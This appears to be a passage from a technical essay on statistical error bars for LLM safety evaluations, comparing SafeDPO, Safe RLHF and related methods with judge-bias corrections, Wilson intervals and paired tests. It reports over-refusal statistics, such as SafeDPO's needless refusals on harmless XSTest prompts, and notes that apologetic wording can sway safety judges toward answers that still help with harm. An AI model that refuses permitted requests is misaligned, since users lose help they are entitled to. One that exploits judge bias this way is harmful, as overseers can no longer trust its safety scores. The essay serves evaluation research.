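*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which correcting for a judge's errors made a comparison of two models less accurate. Language-model judges marked the models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

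The correction made things worse because it divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. The same arithmetic applies to safety judgements, although the judgements here were not about safety. SafeDPO and Safe RLHF write different kinds of answers, so a cost model may not be equally accurate on both.

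*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. It compared four safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on responses from four open models to adversarial prompts. The judges' accuracy varied with the model and the topic and was often close to chance. The sample contained only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals, so the result overstates the problem for ordinary use. Still, people considered 5,205 of those flagged responses harmless.

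In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues had eight judges assess 600 replies from four models. All eight agreed on only 55.5% of the replies, and different judges ranked different models as the safest. One of the eight was a keyword matcher, which lowers the agreement, but individual judges' rankings were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the replies, the top model stayed the same in only 39% to 85% of cases for six of the seven language-model judges. The models' scores were close on this set, so small errors could change the order. The gap between SFT and SafeDPO is far too large for small errors to reverse, but the gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF may be small enough.

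Some of the errors favour particular training methods. Refusals often begin with an apology, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift safety judges' preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that the error rates of four open safety judges changed with the style of a response. DPO on refusals teaches a model to use apologetic wording, so an answer that apologises and then helps anyway, like Beaver-v1's advice on murder weapons, could get a better safety score than it deserves.

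Other errors come from how a judge defines harm, and scoring more responses doesn't remove them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that testers in a multilingual exercise found their language-model judge accepted responses that encouraged malicious ideas, as long as they gave no detailed steps. The judge also misjudged regional context.

### Labelling a fresh sample from each model

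The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the responses that each trained model actually wrote. With these labels, researchers can measure the judge's error rates for that model, or use a simpler correction known as prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human result on the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on the sample:

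$$\hat t = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

Suppose people rate 94% of 200 sampled responses as safe, and the judge rates 96% of the same 200 and 97% of all 800 as safe. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 95%. A refined version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence on the result.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different share of safe responses from the test data. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with labels from each model. The disagreement matters less here because a random sample of the same model's responses to the same prompts avoids the mismatch in safe responses. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 or 15 points.

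The judge may not be worth using for a very safe model. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited responses. With sensitivity and specificity both at 85.83%, the corrected judge is more precise only if the true safe share is between about 39% and 61%. For a model that is 95% safe, both would have to reach about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

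Human labels also contain errors, as the disagreements between *BeaverTails* workers showed, but Lee and colleagues' formulas treat the labels as correct. Several people should therefore label each response without knowing which model wrote it. They also need a written rule for cases such as the pet question, where the answer depends on what "helpful" means.

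## Testing whether a reported safety gain is larger than the noise

In the human study of SafeDPO, annotators judged 94.3% of its answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF. Other questions, or a second set of answers to the same questions, could have reversed that order. The standard error measures how much a rate, or a difference between two rates, typically varies from one sample to the next, so readers can use it to judge which reported safety gains are larger than chance would produce.

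### A gap of 1.1 points between two human safety rates

If $n$ independent responses from each model give safety rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between the rates has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Kim and colleagues generated two responses to each of 100 questions, so each model has 200 responses. If all 200 were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.4 points, more than twice the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap, would run from −3.6 to +5.8 points. SafeDPO could therefore be clearly safer than Safe RLHF, equally safe or somewhat less safe.

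The published rates probably count each annotator's label separately. A rate of 94.3% is exactly 943 of the 1,000 labels that five annotators would give to 200 responses, but no whole number of the 200 responses gives that rate, since 94.3% of 200 is 188.6. Even if all 1,000 labels were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 1.1 points, which is as large as the gap itself.

These labels are not independent, because people who read the same answer usually agree, and two answers to one question tend to be similar. If labels come in groups of $m$ with an average correlation of $\rho$ within a group, then $N$ labels carry about as much information as

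$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. There are ten labels per question here. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 labels would be worth about 270, and the standard error would be 2.1 points.

Kim and colleagues reasonably call the two methods comparable on safety in this study. The result doesn't prove that they are equally safe, since the interval also includes a gap of 5 points.

### 798 prompts and a gap of 3.4 points

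The same formula applies to automated scores, but it needs the number of test prompts. Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both describe the test split of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K as about 3,000 entries, but the results in the SafeDPO paper suggest about 800 test prompts. Most of its harmless ratios, such as 43.75%, 86.25% and 93.88%, are multiples of 1/800 after rounding, and its counts of how often SafeDPO and each baseline gave safe responses to the same prompts add up to 798.

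The most likely explanation is that many entries share a prompt and the split has about 800 distinct prompts. The two extra responses may be padding, since the tests ran on 16 GPUs and software that divides prompts equally among 16 devices would round 798 up to 800. Using 3,000 in the formula would make the standard errors about half their correct size.

We can test SafeDPO's lead over its closest rival in those experiments, DPO-Harmless with a margin of 10. SafeDPO's harmless ratio of 97.24% corresponds to 776 safe responses out of 798, and DPO-Harmless's 93.88% corresponds to 751 out of 800. The gap is 3.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 5.4 points. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in 1,000.

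The interval accounts fairly well for the chance that a model scores higher because the questions in a benchmark happen to suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses this problem with tools from statistics and experimental design. The interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs or consistent errors by the cost model.

### Intervals when almost every response is safe

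The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is poor for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where safety results often lie. For example, SafeDPO responded safely to all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still fail on other unsafe prompts.

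*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually far too small for those with fewer than a few hundred. For example, suppose a model is truly safe 98% of the time and researchers test it on 50 prompts. It has a 36% chance of making no mistakes, in which case the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

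The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true rate that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ unsurprising, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left[\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\;\right].$$

When every response is safe, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For 200 safe responses out of 200, this is 98.1%, so SafeDPO could still fail on about one such prompt in 53.

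| Result | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the small Brazilian-Portuguese model after DPO | 0 of 16 | 0% to 19.4% |
| SafeDPO, safe on unsafe XSTest prompts | 200 of 200 | 98.1% to 100% |
| SafeDPO, safe according to the unified cost model | 776 of 798 | 95.9% to 98.2% |
| DPO-Harmless with a margin of 10, same cost model | 751 of 800 | 92.0% to 95.3% |
| SafeDPO, safe according to GPT-4 | 798 of 798 | 99.5% to 100% |

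Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals and provide a small Python library for them. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every safety rate as equally likely gives a lower limit of 98.2% for 200 out of 200, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters here. A test of 16 prompts can establish little, as the table's upper rows show. The Brazilian-Portuguese model refused no harmful requests in the test, but it might still refuse nearly one in five.

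### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

When two models answer the same prompts, some prompts are hard for both. An analysis of paired results removes this shared difficulty, so it is usually more precise than a comparison of two separate rates. Kim and colleagues published the necessary counts for SafeDPO and five baselines. According to the unified cost model, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF compare as follows:

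| | Safe RLHF safe | Safe RLHF unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **SafeDPO safe** | 701 | 72 |
| **SafeDPO unsafe** | 9 | 16 |

McNemar's test uses only the 81 prompts on which the models differ. If both were equally safe, these prompts should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Let $b$ and $c$ be the two counts, here 72 and 9. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{63}{\sqrt{81}} = 7.$$

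A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the usual 5% level, so prompt sampling cannot plausibly explain SafeDPO's lead. The size of the lead and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a lead of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 10.0. The standard error is 1.09 points with pairing, modestly lower than the 1.27 points from treating the two models as separate samples.

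According to GPT-4, SafeDPO was safe on 27 prompts where Safe RLHF was not, and the reverse never happened. With counts this small, it is better to calculate the probability directly. If each model were equally likely to be the safe one on these prompts, all 27 would favour the same model about once in 67 million trials. SafeDPO's lead is only 3.4 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.6, entirely below the cost model's interval. The prompts were the same, so the disagreement comes mainly from the judges. A tiny p-value shows that a judge scores two models differently, but not that the judge is right about the size of the gap.

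Kim and colleagues don't give paired counts for DPO-Harmless with a margin, but the totals are enough to find the smallest possible value of McNemar's statistic. SafeDPO had 22 unsafe responses and DPO-Harmless had 49. The statistic is smallest if no prompt drew an unsafe response from both models, so that they differ on 22 + 49 = 71 prompts. It is then $27/\sqrt{71} = 3.2$, so the result passes the paired test however the failures overlap, ignoring the two extra responses.

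The bootstrap handles more complicated designs, such as several responses per prompt or several labels per response. It works in four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Keep every response and label that belongs to each prompt drawn, for both models.
3. Recalculate the difference between the models.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

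The bootstrap must resample whole prompts, because drawing individual labels from the human study would treat five opinions about one answer as five separate pieces of evidence. The bootstrap also misses the uncertainty when a model has no failures in the original data, because every resampled set then has none either and the interval has zero width.

### How many prompts a one-point gap needs

Researchers should calculate the sample size before they run a test. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with separate samples for the two models, each model needs about

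$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

responses to different prompts.

| True safety rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 94% and 97% | 750 |
| 97% and 99% | 770 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 |
| 97% and 98% | 3,800 |
| 93.2% and 94.3% | 7,600 |

The 800 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K can therefore detect a 3-point gap near the top of the scale but will usually miss a 1-point gap. The human study would have needed 38 times as many independent responses to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 1.1 points.

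A paired design can reduce these numbers. Suppose two models are safe on 97% and 98% of prompts, and they give different safety results on only 2%. Then about 1,600 shared prompts are enough. If the models never fail on the same prompt, pairing gives no advantage.

The next table applies the same methods to other comparisons that matter for the DPO variants. It uses paired counts where available and otherwise treats the models as separate samples. The human row assumes 200 independent responses per model.

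| Comparison | Judge | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO safer than SFT | Unified cost model | 51.4 | 47.9 to 54.9 |
| DPO-Helpful less safe than SFT | Unified cost model | 7.9 | 3.1 to 12.7 |
| SafeDPO safer than Safe RLHF | Unified cost model | 7.9 | 5.8 to 10.0 |
| SafeDPO safer than Safe RLHF | GPT-4 | 3.4 | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| SafeDPO safer than Safe RLHF | People | 1.1 | −3.6 to 5.8 |
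| SafeDPO safer than DPO-Harmless with margin | Unified cost model | 3.4 | 1.4 to 5.4 |
| DPO-Harmless with margin safer than Safe RLHF | Unified cost model | 4.9 | 2.2 to 7.6 |
| SACPO safer than Safe RLHF | Unified cost model | 0.6 | −2.4 to 3.7 |
| SafeDPO refuses more harmless XSTest prompts than SACPO | GPT-5.1 | 10.0 | 5.5 to 14.5 |

Training the SFT model with DPO on helpfulness preferences does seem to make it less safe, and SafeDPO's needless refusals are too frequent to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. We can't tell from this test set whether SACPO or Safe RLHF is safer.

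### Prompts, responses, judges and training runs

The intervals so far describe how results would change with a new set of prompts. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, presented at ICLR 2026, lists other sources of variation, including response sampling, nondeterministic hardware, and the evaluation procedure. For a training method, the random seed also matters. It sets the order of the training data and other random choices, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models.

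Suppose researchers train $S$ models with one method and sample $m$ responses from each to every one of $K$ prompts. To a good approximation, the variance of the average safety rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SKm}.$$

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the last term in the formula. If differences between prompts account for half of the variation in one model's responses, two responses to each of 100 prompts give as much information as about 133 independent responses. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would give only as much as 200. Adding prompts reduces the last two terms but not the first. The formula leaves out systematic errors by the judge.

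With one trained model per method, $S$ is 1 and nobody can estimate the variation between runs. The interval of 1.4 to 5.4 points for SafeDPO's lead over DPO-Harmless therefore applies only to the two models tested. If each method's harmless ratio varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for the difference between the methods would include zero. The SafeDPO paper doesn't show whether the actual standard deviation is above or below 1 point.

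It does include a repeated experiment for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and reported average scores from the unified models, with standard errors:

| Measure | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO's advantage, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled helpfulness | 4.38 ± 0.11 | 3.25 ± 0.54 | −1.1 to 3.3 |
| Average cost (lower is safer) | −6.23 ± 0.13 | −2.66 ± 0.63 | 1.0 to 6.2 |

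The intervals, calculated here with Welch's t-test, are wide because three runs give only a very rough estimate of the variation. SafeDPO's advantage in average cost is still larger than the noise between runs ($p \approx 0.03$), but its advantage in helpfulness is not ($p \approx 0.17$). Kim and colleagues present both as robust to random initialisation. They don't report harmless ratios for these runs, so we can't tell from this experiment how much that measure varies.

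Safe RLHF's scores varied about five times as much between runs as SafeDPO's. This may reflect the instability of PPO, though three runs of each method are too few to be sure. The main results used a single run of Safe RLHF that scored 4.23 for helpfulness, one point above the method's three-run average. SafeDPO therefore appeared to lead by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 points on the averages.

Readers also need to know what a "±" means. According to the author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation an error bar captures and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error. A 95% interval is wider still, because with so few runs the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of 1.96. If the ± 0.54 in Safe RLHF's helpfulness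 score of 3.25 ± 0.54 is a standard error from three runs, the 95% interval is 3.25 ± 2.3.

Repeated runs are practical for DPO variants. Ten SafeDPO runs would take less than four hours at 23 minutes each, compared with more than three days for ten runs of Safe RLHF's policy training alone.

### Picking the best of many results

The intervals also assume that researchers chose the comparison before seeing the results. If they try many settings and report the best, its score is probably too high, because choosing the highest score favours settings that did well partly by chance.

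Suppose 13 settings all have a true harmless ratio of 95%. On 800 prompts, each measured ratio has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured ratio would on average be 1.3 points above the true value. Nguyen and colleagues tried 13 settings of BSO on Qwen. The bias in their results is probably smaller, because they tested every setting on the same prompts, which makes the errors similar. Even so, a small lead could come entirely from selection. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

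Selection can also make models that received the same treatment look different. Across SafeDPO's five model sizes, the harmless ratio ranges from 95.50% to 97.88%. Testing only the highest against the lowest gives $p = 0.008$, but this overstates the evidence, because picking the extremes of five models amounts to searching all ten possible pairs. Multiplying the p-value by ten (the Bonferroni correction) gives 0.08, and a single test of all five ratios gives about the same. The data don't establish that SafeDPO's safety depends on the starting model.

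Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, even when nobody selects a winner. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's correction controls this risk while losing less power than Bonferroni's. It sorts $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

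B-DPO's lead over SafeDPO on StrongReject shows the effect. The published percentages fit between 311 and 313 scored prompts.

| Model | SafeDPO | B-DPO | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 86.50% | 92.01% | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.51% | 85.62% | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.20% | 73.48% | 0.72 | 0.05 |

None of the three gains is statistically significant after the correction. The clearest one is on Qwen2, the model on which Zhao and colleagues tuned B-DPO using this same test. B-DPO may well be safer, since all three differences favour it and a paired test might be more sensitive, but these numbers alone are not enough to show it.

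### Wilson and clustered intervals in ShallowDefend

Two papers from October 2026 report their uncertainty much more carefully than most of the work on DPO variants. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models to resist harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns of conversation. The model assesses the user's intent and commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse" before replying. One version gets its training reward from a simple rule that checks the decision, and another from a judge model that scores the reply.

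They tested these models and several baselines on 3,738 dialogues from five collections of attacks. The paper gives a Wilson interval for each collection and uses a bootstrap for the overall average, keeping all dialogues about the same harmful request together. The results below are for models trained from Qwen3-8B. MTSA and MUSE-D are baselines that also use DPO, and MHJ is a collection of 537 attacks written by people.

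| Method | Average safety | Safety on MHJ | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.2 ± 1.4 | 53.6 ± 4.2 | 26.0 ± 5.4 |
| MTSA | 84.8 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 3.8 | 38.4 ± 6.0 |
| MUSE-D | 85.7 ± 1.2 | 61.5 ± 4.1 | 20.4 ± 5.0 |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 93.4 ± 0.9 | 75.2 ± 3.6 | 26.4 ± 5.4 |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 87.6 ± 1.1 | 63.1 ± 4.0 | 16.8 ± 4.6 |

Ma and colleagues use the intervals to limit their claims. On MHJ, the rule-trained model leads MTSA by 4.3 points, but they say the test doesn't distinguish between them. They also acknowledge the rise in over-refusal, from 7.2% for the original Qwen3-8B, as a real drawback.

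In one case their reading is too cautious. They treat the judge-trained model and MUSE-D as comparable, partly because the intervals overlap on every collection. The intervals for the two averages overlap as well, but the interval for a difference isn't the sum of two half-widths. Half-widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\sqrt{1.1^2+1.2^2} \approx 1.6.$$

The difference is 1.9 ± 1.6 points, an interval that excludes zero. Two intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, but a difference can also be significant when they do overlap. The table contains many comparisons, so a lead this narrow still deserves little weight.

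By contrast, the intervals for individual collections are too narrow. The 516 dialogues in the AdvBench collection are mostly five different attacks on each of about 104 harmful requests, but a Wilson interval treats them as independent. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be about 1.5 times as wide. Ma and colleagues' clustered bootstrap handles this correctly, but they apply it only to the overall average.

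Five additional judges also scored every model. The rule-trained Qwen model came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and collection, and had the highest score outright in 22. Its average lead over the strongest baseline on MHJ was 2.6 points under these judges, compared with 4.3 under the main one. The judge-trained model fell outside the top two in nine combinations. One of the five judges, HarmBench-13B, had supplied that model's training reward, so it isn't an independent check of that model, although the paper describes all five as held out from training.

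All these intervals cover only the sampling noise of the evaluation. They don't account for variation between training runs or for a badly configured baseline. With its published settings, DPO barely changed Qwen3-8B, and Ma and colleagues had to raise the learning rate and train for eight epochs to get the result in the table. Even a narrow interval around the earlier result would have been misleading.

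### 174,000 prompts from 200 requests

The multilingual study *How I Aligned Your Model* shows most clearly why related prompts must stay together. Its HarmBench test expands 200 harmful requests into about 174,000 translated prompts in 60 languages, with different wording and details.

Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts. If all 174,000 prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.16 points. Resampling the original requests 2,000 times, with all versions of each request kept together, gave an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%, which is about nine times as wide. The prompts therefore estimate this rate about as precisely as roughly 2,000 independent prompts would.

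The same results include a case where the bootstrap understates uncertainty. The model gave no harmful answers to the 200 original English requests, and the paper lists the interval as 0.0% to 0.0%. A Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%. The zero-width interval therefore doesn't establish that the true rate is zero, but the conclusion that the model is less safe after translation still holds, since 1.9% is far below 12.2%.

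The study also compares plain translations with versions that refer to local groups, places or events. It tests the difference in each language with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of each difference, and the sign test, which uses only its direction. Holm's correction adjusts for the number of models. For GPT-OSS-20B, only the sign test gave a significant result. Local references reduced harmful answers in 40 of the 53 languages that showed any difference ($p < 0.001$), but the average reduction was only 0.11 points, and the Wilcoxon test gave $p = 0.056$. Both tests treat languages as independent, although every language uses versions of the same requests, so the p-values are weak evidence of whether the result would hold for a new set of requests.

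To check the judge, the researchers had models from another family rescore 5,000 of the responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 for needless refusals but only 0.40 and 0.46 for harmful answers, mainly because the original judge was stricter.

Despite this disagreement, the full training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, reduced harmful answers according to all three judges, by 8.4 to 13.7 points with the original judge and by 6.5 to 17.0 points with the other two. The separate effect of the DPO stage was smaller and less certain. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, harmful answers rose by 0.5 points with the original judge and 0.4 points with one new judge, but fell by 0.4 points with the other. Both new judges are Llama models, so they are less independent of that model than of the others.

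*How I Aligned Your Model* also avoids one kind of selection bias, because it fixed the random seed in advance and reported the final fine-tuning checkpoint instead of picking the best one. Using a single fixed seed makes the run easier to repeat but does not measure the variation between runs.

### A checklist for readers

1. **Count the distinct prompts.** Convert percentages back into whole numbers of responses. If they don't fit the stated test size, look for repeated prompts or missing scores.
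2. **Calculate an interval for the difference.** Use paired results if the paper gives them, and a Wilson interval for any single rate near 0% or 100%.
3. **Look for related data.** Translations, rewordings, repeated responses and several labels for one answer should stay together in the analysis.
4. **Check what each "±" covers.** It may describe prompts, labels or training runs, and it may be a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval.
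5. **Count the training runs.** One model per method supports a claim about two models, not two methods.
6. **Ask how the researchers chose the winning setting.** If they used the test prompts, expect a smaller gain on new ones.
7. **Count the comparisons.** One significant result among 20 is weak evidence.
8. **Compare the gap across judges.** If its size changes by more than the intervals allow, a larger test with the same judge won't resolve the disagreement.
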